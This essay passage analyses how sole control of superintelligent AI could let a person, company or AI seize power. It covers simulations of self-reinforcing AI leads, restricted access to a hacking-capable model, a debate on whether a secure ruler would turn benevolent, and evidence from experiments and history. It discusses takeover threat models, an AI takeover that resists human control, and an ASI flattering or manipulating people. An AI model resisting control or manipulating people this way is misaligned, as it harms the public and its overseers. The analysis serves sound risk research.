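A shortage of chips slows the leader down because it can't use more AI than its hardware can run. But a richer country can buy more hardware, use more AI, learn from using it and become richer again. This accumulation-driven path is fairly slow compared with the frontier-driven path, in which better AI helps its owner build better AI. If that happens quickly enough to outweigh copying, λ₁ is positive and the lead widens regardless of the other parameters.

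Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly chosen numbers. The simulation had 4,000 runs of 20 years each, 500 for each combination of four head starts (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) and two speeds of investment. Depending on the combination, the lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs and grew to a hundredfold difference in income in 39% to 62%. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but still small, with the leader's income on average only 30% higher after 20 years. Longer head starts made hundredfold leads more common but hardly affected how often the lead faded.

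These percentages depend on the range assumed for λ₁, so they are not forecasts. The simulation chose λ₁ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which meant that AI progress reinforced itself by assumption in about five eighths of the runs. The upper limit comes partly from a guess that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software would survive copying. Within this model, a hundredfold lead depends almost entirely on whether AI research reinforces itself faster than rivals can copy it. Of the 2,024 runs that reached such a lead, 1,942 had a positive λ₁, 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and two through the feedback between quality and use. If λ₁ was positive in about 2,500 runs, as expected, then roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold lead, compared with between 5% and 6% of the others.

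The same distinction determines whether a follower can recover. Sytsma took the runs that had reached a hundredfold lead and restarted them from the point where the leader's income was five times the follower's, this time with the follower responding. The table shows the share of hundredfold leads that the strongest version of each response prevented within the 20 years.

| Follower's response | AI progress reinforces itself | It does not |
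|---|---|---|
| Restricting the leader's chips and its expansion of hardware | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Limiting the use of the leader's AI in other countries | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The right-hand column comes from only about 80 runs. The model keeps its parameters fixed until the follower intervenes, and Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would level off at some very large size. The model also leaves out alliances and war, although a rival that was falling behind might attack. Its findings about timing are more reliable. On the frontier-driven path, a hundredfold lead took about ten years on average to develop, and early intervention worked better than later intervention of the same strength.

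### How large the gaps are now

In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview republished by The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson said that the warning signs of a coup include the gaps between the leading AI companies and between their models and open ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, one of the skills that would be most useful in a coup.

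Both figures suggest that copying still works and that exclusive access to any one ability doesn't last long. But they don't cover models that companies keep to themselves. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The true gap is therefore probably wider than three months, by an unknown amount. Withholding models could also slow copying because, as Forethought notes, foreign developers can train their own models on the output of models that companies sell access to, but not on the output of models kept internal. Still, if two competing companies have such models, neither has sole control.

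There is also evidence that AI progress has begun to reinforce itself. The independent evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. If frontier progress is now twice as fast, a three-month delay sets a developer back as much as a six-month delay did before. In the table of growing economies, a constant lag in time likewise produced a widening gap in size.

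METR's estimate supports part of the frontier-driven path, but it doesn't establish that λ₁ is positive. Rivals may be getting similar help from their own AI, and λ₁ depends on how much of the leader's advantage remains after rivals have copied what they can. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redaction makes the estimate harder for outsiders to check and is a small example of a leader trying to prevent copying.

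### Who had access to Claude Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could discover and exploit software flaws on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. At first, Anthropic gave access only to its staff and a few customers. It later extended access, for defensive work, to partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that run important software and infrastructure. The partners included Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase.

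This restriction may have made a coup less likely. The Forethought report describes hacking military robots as one path to a coup, and a small group could attempt far more with Mythos than without it. If defenders repair their systems before such abilities spread, the group will find fewer flaws to exploit. But the restriction also let one company decide, by its own criteria, which organisations were important enough to protect. A government that needs a foreign company's permission to defend its networks has lost some of its independence, and plotters would have good reason to infiltrate or pressure that company.

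Later evidence suggests that the benefit to defenders was limited. Epoch AI's figure implies that they might have about half a year before downloadable models caught up, and repairs take time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

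The episode shows that a safety decision can produce exclusive access even if nobody is planning a coup. It is weaker evidence about what a plotter could do, because a plotter would keep the model and its abilities secret, whereas Anthropic announced the restriction and shared the model with companies including Google, one of its main competitors.

The American government has also tried to influence who works on dangerous capabilities. According to a New York Times report summarised by Digg in December 2026, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings. According to Transformer's *The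 strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three proposals in Congress would go further and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

A regulator with the power to block models could stop a company from building up a secret lead. It would be less able to restrain a president, because all three proposals would put it inside the Commerce Department, which answers to the White House. Davidson told AXRP that no explicit checks stopped the executive branch from demanding AI without safeguards, and that the companies might be in a weak position to refuse.

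## Would a secure controller become benevolent? The moral argument

If a president or the head of a company gained sole control of an ASI, nearly everything afterwards would depend on what that person wanted. Many people find this frightening because they picture the tyrants of the past. Seth Herd, who expects developers to build AI that follows instructions, thinks the past is a poor guide. In 2026 he defended that view in a written debate with a critic who goes by cousin_it. They privately exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month, revising their essays in response to each other, and still disagreed when they published.

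Both would prefer no ASI, or ASI that followed human morality instead of somebody's orders. Herd thinks the world may get neither, so he asks how much harm obedient ASI would do if one person controlled it.

### Why Herd expects a secure ruler to be kind

Herd starts from the claim that the vast majority of people are "basically good", meaning that they wish others more good than ill. He thinks this is true even of most people whom psychiatrists class as psychopaths. Someone who would give up almost nothing for a stranger still qualifies, as long as they would rather see the stranger happy than miserable.

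His next premise is that rulers have mostly caused suffering while pursuing other things, such as wealth or safety, or because they were incompetent and badly informed. An ASI would produce the wealth without anyone's labour, protect the ruler from rebels and predict which policies would cause famine. Generosity would also require very little sacrifice. Suppose that a ruler cares about everyone else one hundredth as much as about themselves, and that extra wealth matters less the more its owner already has. A ruler who maximises ln(own wealth) + 0.01 × ln(others' wealth) would give away about 1% of the total. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, that 1% would be about ten times what the world now produces.

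Herd also expects the ruler to become a better person. He thinks that circumstances largely shape character and that fear and competition make people worse. A ruler nobody could threaten would still hear critics call them a tyrant and a buffoon, and would probably ask the ASI whether the critics had a point. Herd doubts that the ASI would flatter anyone by accident. The ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember doing so, unlike someone who deceives themselves without noticing.

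Finally, Herd thinks few rulers would bind themselves against changing their minds, because that would mean giving up freedom. A ruler's initial wishes would then matter less than what they came to want over decades or centuries. A ruler called Sam might make everyone celebrate "Samday" every week for a thousand years, but Herd thinks most people would rather spend eternity as a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy.

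On this basis, Herd estimates that rule by the people most likely to gain control would have a 90–99% chance of a good to very good outcome and a 1–10% chance of a very bad one. He expects most rulers to settle on freedom and welfare for everyone, while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. He also says that his guesses are unreliable, that hardly anyone has analysed the question, and that it is all "far too uncertain to bet the future on."

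All four premises are empirical, so evidence about people could in principle confirm or refute them, although nobody has observed a ruler with truly secure power. The moral judgement is in the word "good", by which Herd means that both the people living in such a future and most thoughtful people today would approve of it. Someone who thinks it gravely wrong to rule people without their consent could accept every premise and still reject the conclusion.

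### The case against relying on goodwill

According to cousin_it, subjects have usually fared worse the more absolute their ruler's power was. His example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. Herd blames the rubber trade for the cruelty in the Congo, and an ASI would remove that motive. But cousin_it replies that people a ruler doesn't need are not safe either, since the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour and treated them terribly. Herd answers that the United States wanted their land.

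cousin_it imagines a ruler with land and wealth to spare, and asks why existing people should receive any of it. The ruler could create new creatures that were more pleasing, or keep the people they liked and discard the rest. Herd's premise that most people have some goodwill towards others leaves open which others would benefit. In a separate discussion, one commenter argued that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human, so even a ruler who craved company might not need people. Another thought the wish for affection from real humans was too strong for AI companions to satisfy.

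Other weak motives besides charity also become cheap to satisfy. One critic of the idea that the powerful will spare 1% of their wealth points out that they also have some urge to dominate others. In the example above, a ruler who gave domination the same small weight as charity would spend the same amount on each. Herd thinks the outcome depends on whether empathy outweighs sadism, but a ruler can act on both, so some subjects might live in comfort while others live at the mercy of someone cruel.

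A ruler who meant well towards everyone could still do great harm. cousin_it suggests that a religious ruler might impose conversion therapy on gay people, or that an ideological one might try to remake human nature as the Soviet Union did. He doesn't expect an honest ASI to prevent this, because rulers prefer advisers who agree with them. As an example, he cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on the government. A ruler with a flattering AI might retreat into a private world where other people seemed less and less real. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a similar danger, in which everyone around a lone dictator is completely dependent on the dictator and afraid to argue.

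Herd concedes much of this. He accepts that leaders attract flatterers, defend their bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that these habits may lead them to order an ASI to flatter them. He still thinks that deliberately blinding oneself is a kind of weakness, and unlikely in someone bold enough to seize power. That is a guess about personality, and the opposite guess seems at least as reasonable, since someone who has just seized control of the world has a lot to justify.

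Their other main disagreement is about wealth. cousin_it thinks people can't be all that good by nature, because rich societies haven't ended homelessness even though they could easily prevent it. Herd replies that even the scraps would be enormous once AI had multiplied the world's wealth. cousin_it answers that competition can consume any amount of wealth, which is a strong reply if several rulers are competing but a weak one if a single ruler has no rivals.

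### Whether time would improve a ruler

One commenter on the debate doubted that safety makes people better, arguing that moral progress often comes from hardship and discomfort, which a ruler with an ASI would never have to face. People with more leisure than their ancestors have often spent it on entertainment, and an ASI could provide far better entertainment. The commenter also imagined a three-year-old with an ASI that obeyed every command. The child's mind would mature only if the child asked for that. The child would be safe and rich, with a perfectly informed adviser, but would probably not grow into a wise adult.

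Herd relies on the ruler having a very long time to ask for moral guidance. The same commenter objected that the ruler might first request something that closed off later improvement, such as a strange change to their own mind. If the daily chance of asking for guidance is *p* and the daily chance of a request that rules it out is *q*, guidance comes first with probability *p* / (*p* + *q*). If both chances are 1 in 10,000, the result is 50%. If the damaging request is three times as likely, it is 25%. More time makes it more certain that one of the two will happen, but doesn't change which is likelier to come first. Herd's optimism about long reflection therefore requires *q* to be much smaller than *p*. His premise that few people would bind themselves doesn't guarantee this, because a ruler could close off improvement by accident while looking for pleasure.

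How the AI frames questions would matter too. An AI that kept pointing out contradictions between what the ruler said today and yesterday might lead them towards a consistent philosophy. Another might tell the ruler, correctly, that they would be happier if they took up Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. Both could be obeying orders, but what the ruler wants will partly depend on earlier conversations with the AI, so the people who design how it gives advice could influence the ruler's values.

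Herd answered the commenter by falling back on a simpler claim. He said he didn't expect anyone to change their values, and that a ruler who even slightly preferred people's welfare to their suffering would only need to tell the ASI to improve their lives. The objections about comfort and early mistakes weaken this claim less because it doesn't require moral growth. But it no longer supports the idea that secure power improves people, and it depends entirely on the values the ruler started with.

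Another reader pointed out that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A dictator with the same worry might try to control everyone's opinions. Herd agreed that the worry would remain, but thought it much milder than the fear that a successor would torture the ruler's family. He said the simplest way to win approval would be to give people what they want. He added that a ruler could instead have the ASI make everyone admire the ruler, and that this need not be very harmful in itself. Many people would find that remark alarming because they would count such manipulation as a serious harm.

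### Who would seize the world

Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who studies coups, has written rough notes on whether it would be worse for a human or an AI to take over. He argues that a human ruler should be judged by what someone is like given that they have seized power, rather than by what a randomly chosen person is like. Respect for law and for other people's freedom would stop many people from trying. Davidson expects a high proportion of the rest to be self-obsessed and callous.

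The chance of a sadistic ruler depends heavily on this selection. Suppose one person in a hundred is sadistic enough to produce a terrible future. If such people are eleven times as likely as others to end up in control, the chance of a sadistic ruler is 10%, the top of Herd's range. If they are twenty times as likely, it is about 17%. Herd thinks the true share of such people is below 1%, perhaps far below, and that the powerful are only modestly worse than average. He points out that people often gain power by seeming trustworthy. He also expects decent people to seize control if their AI warns them that the alternative is disaster. That would make the average usurper better, but any usurper could cite such a warning as an excuse.

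Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. Evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AI only for being helpful and kind. Developers can also monitor an AI far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Humans sometimes want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which seems less likely in an AI. A human ruler might also be less competent and blunder in a dangerous situation, such as an exchange of threats, unless they followed an AI's advice.

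Davidson also gives substantial reasons on the other side. An AI takeover would show that training had failed, at least in teaching the AI to accept human control. The AI's values might be so alien that it created nothing people would recognise as valuable, whereas nearly all humans care about things like love, friendship and games. Future AI may also spend most of its training on automated tasks that reward success more than kindness. He agrees with Herd that much bad behaviour is a means to an end, so a selfish person who already ruled the world would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

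Readers disputed the comparison. One thought Davidson's conclusion would hold if alignment turned out to be easy, but expected newer training methods to make it hard. Another argued that almost no human wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unintended goals might well cause extinction, after which nothing could improve. The comparison is relevant to whether developers should build AI that obeys or AI with morals of its own. It is less useful for predicting how a human ruler would behave, because a human could be preferable to a badly trained AI and still be terrible.

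### Rulers who want others to suffer

Fear of a sadistic ruler with advanced technology predates the current debate. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe malevolence in terms of manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think people with these traits may be especially common among leaders, because such people often crave power and their traits may help them get it. The most dangerous would control their impulses and pass for selfless visionaries, so ordinary screening would probably miss them. If such a dictator used aligned AI to rule forever, nobody could restrain their cruelty.

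Althaus and Baumann treat the historical link between cruel leaders and atrocities with caution, because political instability or extreme ideology might explain more of the harm than the leaders' cruelty does. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great damage.

Herd's reasoning works much better for selfish rulers than for sadistic ones, a distinction that *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* draws. A selfish ruler has no objection to other people's happiness and might accept a small payment to reduce suffering. A sadist wants the suffering itself, so more wealth and better technology would make things worse. Some people would remove their own cruel urges if they could, and an ASI might help them. Others regard empathy as weakness. The essay quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who sees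 no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after gaining power.

Fanatics pose a different problem, because they may be sincere and even self-sacrificing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines them as people who are absolutely certain, divide humanity into good and evil, and are willing to use any means. They treat doubt as a sin, so they would not use an honest adviser as Herd expects. The essay describes a hypothetical theocratic leader who has had thousands tortured and killed, and who obtains an ASI in 2040. To accept the truth, he would have to admit that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his interests might spare him that pain and reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

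The essay also reports a survey on eternal punishment. The survey covered 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion in the analysis. One question was whether people should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed, also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. The share was 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

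These figures don't show that a tenth of people would create a hell if they could. The question was abstract, the online samples were not representative, and many participants contradicted themselves between questions. The results also exclude about two thirds of the people questioned. But even if the true percentages were a small fraction of these, they would be a serious problem for Herd's first premise, because a person can wish most people well and still want a few million others to suffer forever.

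### A kind ruler could still waste the future

A ruler who harmed nobody might still achieve only a small part of what an ASI made possible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly ideal. It rejects the "easy eutopia" view, on which a wide variety of futures would be about as good as possible, so a free and prosperous world would be enough. For example, a ruler might give every human a long and happy life but ignore the suffering of sentient AI, or leave empty distant galaxies that could have supported many more good lives.

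Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people with ASI would converge on the right values after enough reflection. If they would, even a global dictator might produce a nearly ideal future, and a surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this. The essay gives several reasons for doubt. People now agree about goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement may break down once everyone has plenty of both. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people walking in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

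An ASI could correct a ruler's factual mistakes and faulty logic without removing such differences. The ruler also might not want to act on the argument. Forethought distinguishes someone who wants to help the poor, and happens to think this is best, from someone who wants to do whatever is best and would switch to something else on learning it was better. Herd's kind ruler could easily be the former. Past victims of injustice often won better treatment by organising and protesting. Chickens cannot do that, and a ruler could design digital minds that never complained.

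MacAskill now thinks that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth only 5–10% as much as the best achievable one. According to the essay, any nearly ideal future would probably come mostly from trade between people with different values, which is impossible if one person owns everything. *The value of moral diversity* illustrates the loss with a model in which 1 person in 10,000 wants to use distant space in the best way, another 1 in 10,000 wants to use it in an incompatible way, and everyone else cares only about nearby galaxies. A single ruler chosen at random has a 0.01% chance of using distant space well. If many thousands of people share power, the two minorities can buy distant space cheaply from the rest, and about half of it goes to good use.

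The model depends heavily on guesses. Forethought estimates that the share of people with the right values and enough commitment is between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million. The model also assumes that those in power differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. A larger group is also more likely to contain somebody who wants to destroy everything, which matters if one person could do so alone.

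### How a small risk can outweigh a large chance of good

On Herd's estimates, a good outcome is at least nine times as likely as a very bad one. That favours a single ruler only if the very bad outcome isn't bad enough to outweigh those odds. Let the best achievable future be worth 1 and an empty universe 0, and let *r* be the chance of a sadistic or fanatical ruler. If any other ruler achieves a share *v* of the best future's value, the expected value falls to zero when the future under a sadistic or fanatical ruler is worth −(1 − *r*) × *v* / *r*. The table gives the absolute value of that number.

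| Chance of a terrible ruler (*r*) | Others achieve the best future (*v* = 1) | Others achieve a tenth of it (*v* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 19 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 |

If there is a 5% risk of a cruel ruler and all other rulers would be ideal, the cruel ruler's future must be 19 times as bad as the best future is good to cancel the expected benefit. If the other rulers would waste nine tenths of the future's potential, it can be less than twice as bad as the best future is good and still cancel the benefit. The small risk of a cruel ruler therefore matters much more if a kind ruler might not use the future well.

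How bad the terrible future would be depends partly on an empirical question, which is how much suffering the controller would want to cause. A sadist might be content with a few thousand victims, which would be horrifying but a tiny number compared with a galaxy full of happy people. A fanatic who believed that most of humanity deserved hell might devote far more resources to it. It also depends on the moral question of how much happiness could make up for extreme suffering. Some people think no amount could, and for them even the 1% at the bottom of Herd's range would be decisive.

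A negative result wouldn't prove that several rulers would be better. If a hundred people chosen in the same way each held a hundredth of the power, the expected share held by terrible people would still be 5%, and at least one of the hundred would almost certainly be terrible. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics who controlled just 1% of the reachable universe could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Dividing power reduces this danger only if the other rulers are able and willing to intervene.

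Herd would prefer a small cooperative group to control one ASI, because its members' wishes would roughly average out. If five people decided by majority vote, and each had an independent 5% chance of being terrible, the chance of a terrible majority would be about 0.1%. This works only if no member can gain by turning on the others, so the ASI would have to refuse any member's order to betray the rest. The members' characters would also have to be independent, which is unlikely if they came to power through a coup, because plotters choose their partners.

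## What experiments and history show about people with power

If rulers behave badly mainly because they fear losing power, as Herd believes, then leaders whom nobody can replace should behave better. Psychologists can test this on a small scale by giving people power over strangers and varying how secure their position is. History offers much larger examples, but those rulers were not randomly assigned to secure or insecure positions.

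### Leaders who could lose their position

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments in which participants led small groups. Each leader directed the others' work, evaluated them and decided their rewards. The researchers told some leaders that their position was fixed and others that roles might change depending on performance. In a third set of groups, everyone had equal authority. The experimenter then mentioned, as if in passing, that one member was especially good at the task.

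*Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes experiments on leaders who strongly desired authority and might lose their position. In one, they could make a skilled group member the director, builder or timekeeper for a puzzle-building task, and they tended to choose timekeeper. In another, they chose to send the skilled member away and keep an inept one. In a third, they withheld most of the best clues from their own group. Leaders who desired authority just as strongly did none of this when their position was secure. Those who mainly wanted admiration helped the group whether or not their position was secure. Maner and Mead report that leaders served the group's goals in most cases.

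From these results, Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may corrupt people more than absolute power does. This is the best experimental support for Herd's view, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. Leaders with a fixed position didn't need to defend their rank, so they had nothing to gain by sabotaging the group. The experiments don't show how such leaders would respond to other temptations. The people who misbehaved were also those who agreed with statements such as "I would enjoy having authority over people", and such people are probably overrepresented among those who would try to take control of an ASI.

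The selfish behaviour also disappeared when the group was competing with a rival group. Foreign rivals may therefore give a national leader a reason to promote talented people, and a sole ruler of the world would not have that reason. But leaders can also exaggerate the threat from rivals. In an experiment in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, participants could pay to make threats to their group look worse than they were. Those in privileged positions spent a larger share of their money on this, even though it put the group at risk.

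A ruler could still feel threatened even if their position were completely safe. *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (Fast and Chen, 2009) found in four studies that powerful people became aggressive when they felt incompetent in the area where they had power. Two studies measured power at work, one asked people to recall a powerful role, and one assigned power in the laboratory. When the researchers boosted participants' sense of self-worth, the aggression disappeared. An ASI could reassure a ruler in the same way. It could also make the ruler feel more incompetent, because they would work every day with an adviser that was better at ruling.

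High office also gives people both power over others and control over their own lives. Surveys of 793 adults in Poland and 445 employees in the United States measured the two separately. People who reported more power over others were more verbally aggressive or more willing to exploit people. Those who reported more control over their own lives were less so, although the American result was only marginally significant. In a further survey of 557 Polish employees, senior managers had more of both than junior staff, and the two effects partly cancelled out. A sole controller of ASI would have an extreme amount of both. The surveys don't show which effect would be stronger in that case, and they don't establish cause, since aggressive people may feel more powerful.

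### Leaders who had nothing to fear

Other experiments gave leaders complete security and a reason to be selfish. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 business students and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader anonymously divided money with one or three followers, who had no say and could not retaliate. The leader could keep the default division, give up a little to make it equal, or take an extra 50 points while the followers lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and the followers lost 180. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who chose either selfish option.

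| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders became more selfish as their power increased, even though nobody threatened them. A second experiment tested whether leaders were breaking rules they accepted. Before 168 participants became leaders, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers announced the result. All leaders then made five decisions with one follower and three options. The high-power group, 72 leaders chosen at random, received two more followers for the next five decisions and a fourth option for the last five. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with low power never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those with high power.

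Scores on a personality test for honesty predicted how leaders behaved at first, but extra power still affected leaders with high scores. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone. This suggests that choosing someone honest may not be enough to ensure a safe ruler, although a personality questionnaire is a weak test of character.

The design has two weaknesses as a test of what power does to people. With three followers, the selfish choice took 20 points from each instead of 60 from one, so leaders may have felt that they were harming each person less. The fourth option also tripled the leader's possible gain. In the second experiment, the estimated chance that a leader would be selfish in all five decisions rose only from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, but then to 39% with the larger prize. Much of what the researchers call corruption could be an ordinary response to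 a larger possible gain.

That interpretation would reconcile the two sets of experiments, because in both, people harmed others when they stood to gain from it. Leaders in unstable positions sabotaged their groups to protect their rank, and secure leaders took money to enrich themselves. An ASI might remove both motives, but a ruler who wanted something only other people could supply, such as obedience or admiration, would still have a reason to harm them.

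*Does power corrupt the mind?* describes a later experiment with a similar design and 445 business students. Leaders with more ways to divide the money again acted more selfishly. Those with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way, and suggestive evidence linked this change to their greater selfishness as a cause. If so, power may change a ruler's moral reasoning as well as what the ruler can get away with. An honest adviser would then have to argue with someone whose moral reasoning was already getting worse.

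The effect of power depends on the person. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. When people felt powerful, they acted less selfishly if being moral was central to their identity and more selfishly if it was unimportant to them. The researchers attributed this difference to moral awareness, which power increased in the first group and reduced in the second. On this evidence, secure power would make good rulers better and bad rulers worse, so who gains control would matter even more than the average effect of power.

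### How well the experiments have held up

Many studies in this field ask people to write about a time when they had power, then measure how they behave, without giving them any actual power. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned whether the effects of this technique replicate. In their own four experiments, the effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour shrank or reversed when participants found it hard to think of an example. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* reports little or no effect of power on motor skills, which casts doubt on the same technique, although it tested dexterity rather than morals.

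The technique may still have some value. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) combined studies of many kinds of subtle prompts and found a moderate effect on behaviour that remained after adjustment for unpublished results. But psychology experiments are often too small. Across 200 meta-analyses covering nearly 8,000 papers, only about 8% of studies had enough statistical power to reliably detect the effect they tested for.

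The most relevant overview, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped, gave or cooperated. It made little difference whether experimenters assigned people a powerful role or asked them to remember one. Published and unpublished studies didn't differ significantly either, so journals' preference for exciting results doesn't by itself explain the missing effect.

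The average combines very different results for public and private behaviour. Power made participants 0.75 standard deviations more generous when others could see what they did. When nobody could see, the estimate was −0.37, though its confidence interval just included zero. These estimates come from only 10 and 13 results. The exact figures should also be treated with caution because the paper's tables contain errors, with some results falling outside their own confidence intervals. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, people whose desire for power had been aroused also gave away more money, but the effect depended on whether others were present.

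If this pattern is real, the powerful are generous partly because they want a good reputation. Herd's ruler, who would rather be a hero than a villain, fits this pattern well. But to stay generous, the ruler would have to keep caring about the opinion of people who had nothing to offer in return. A ruler who controlled what everyone saw could also keep a good reputation without being generous.

Evidence about hoarding information is mixed too. *When those who know do share* tested whether power makes people withhold information their group needs, and found that it did not. This is consistent with Maner and Mead, who found hoarding only in leaders with a strong desire for authority and an unstable position. It suggests that power alone has less effect than the saying "power corrupts" implies. The experiments with real money are the most informative, but they used students, lasted at most a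 few sessions and gave the leaders control over less than a hundred dollars.

### Fear and repression

Political scientists have found a similar link between threat and cruelty in governments. Christian Davenport's 2007 review, *State Repression and Political Order*, describes a "law of coercive responsiveness," under which governments almost always respond to protests, strikes and rebellions with some form of repression. The pattern holds across many countries and measures, which is rare in the field. It is much less clear whether repression then reduces dissent.

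Fear of a coup can make repression more violent. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, Sheena Greitens compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. Dictators who feared their own officers split the security services into competing agencies and filled them with people from a narrow loyal group. These agencies knew little about the population, so they used indiscriminate violence where better-informed police would have arrested a few people. An ASI could end this kind of violence by identifying exactly who threatened the ruler, but it would also let the ruler silence every opponent without attracting attention.

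The link is difficult to interpret because governments also act before anyone protests. Emily Ritter and Courtenay Conrad have pointed out that a government that has frightened everyone into silence appears in the data to face no threat. North Korea has few protests and one of the most repressive governments in the world. Its leaders may still be afraid, but a researcher who counts protests can't distinguish a secure dictator from a frightened one who is good at preventing protests.

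Fear also leads rulers to make concessions. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century largely to prevent revolution. A promise of higher wages or welfare would not have been enough, because elites could have broken it once the threat had passed. If they are right, rulers with nothing to fear would lose one of the main reasons for reform as well as a reason for repression.

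### Famine, bad information and the refusal to listen

Herd estimates that under dictatorships, famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. An honest ASI could have predicted these famines, so the ratio affects how much harm we should expect good advice to prevent. Historical records only partly support the estimate. The Soviet famine of the early 1930s killed between 5.5 and 8.7 million people. Soviet archives list about 800,000 executions between 1921 and 1953 and about 1.6 million deaths in labour camps, so the famine killed roughly three times as many people as the executions and camps combined. China comes closer to Herd's ratio. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959–61 range from about 15 million to more than 40 million, while Mao's political campaigns probably killed several million. Nazi Germany is the opposite case, since it deliberately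 murdered about six million Jews.

These famines are also hard to classify as mistakes. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared calculated that China had enough food in 1959 to prevent mass starvation. The government had set grain quotas in advance and couldn't or wouldn't adjust them when the harvest fell, so the regions that grew the most food per person often had the most deaths. Better information would have helped with this, but some information did reach the leadership. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the policy. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who agreed, and the worst of the famine followed. Whatever caused the Soviet famine, Stalin's government chose to bar starving peasants from leaving Ukraine in January 1933.

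The Ryazan meat campaign is a clearer case of bad information. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the party chief of a Soviet province, promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple its meat deliveries in a year. He met the target by having farms slaughter dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying animals from other provinces. Production collapsed the following year, and Larionov killed himself. With an ASI, Khrushchev could have learned within seconds that the promise was impossible. But he had created the pressure for such promises himself by calling on the country to overtake the United States in meat production. A ruler with no rival would have had less reason to set such a target, which supports Herd's more general argument about competition.

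### Serfs and rubber

Greed is a separate explanation from error, and it is the main one in Herd's other two cases. Russian nobles could have improved their serfs' lives by demanding less labour and money, but they would have lost income. Herd concludes that most nobles were selfish and few were sadistic, and he thinks some of the worst treatment occurred when nobles faced ruin. He learned about the period entirely by asking AI models, so his account is more an illustration than a historical finding.

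Under the same system, Darya Saltykova, a sadistic noblewoman near Moscow, tortured serfs for years while officials ignored their complaints and punished some of those who complained. In 1768 the authorities finally convicted her of killing 38 people. Her cruelty was unusual, and it ended because a higher authority intervened. Serfdom ended partly because of fear. Tsar Alexander II told the Moscow nobility in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below.

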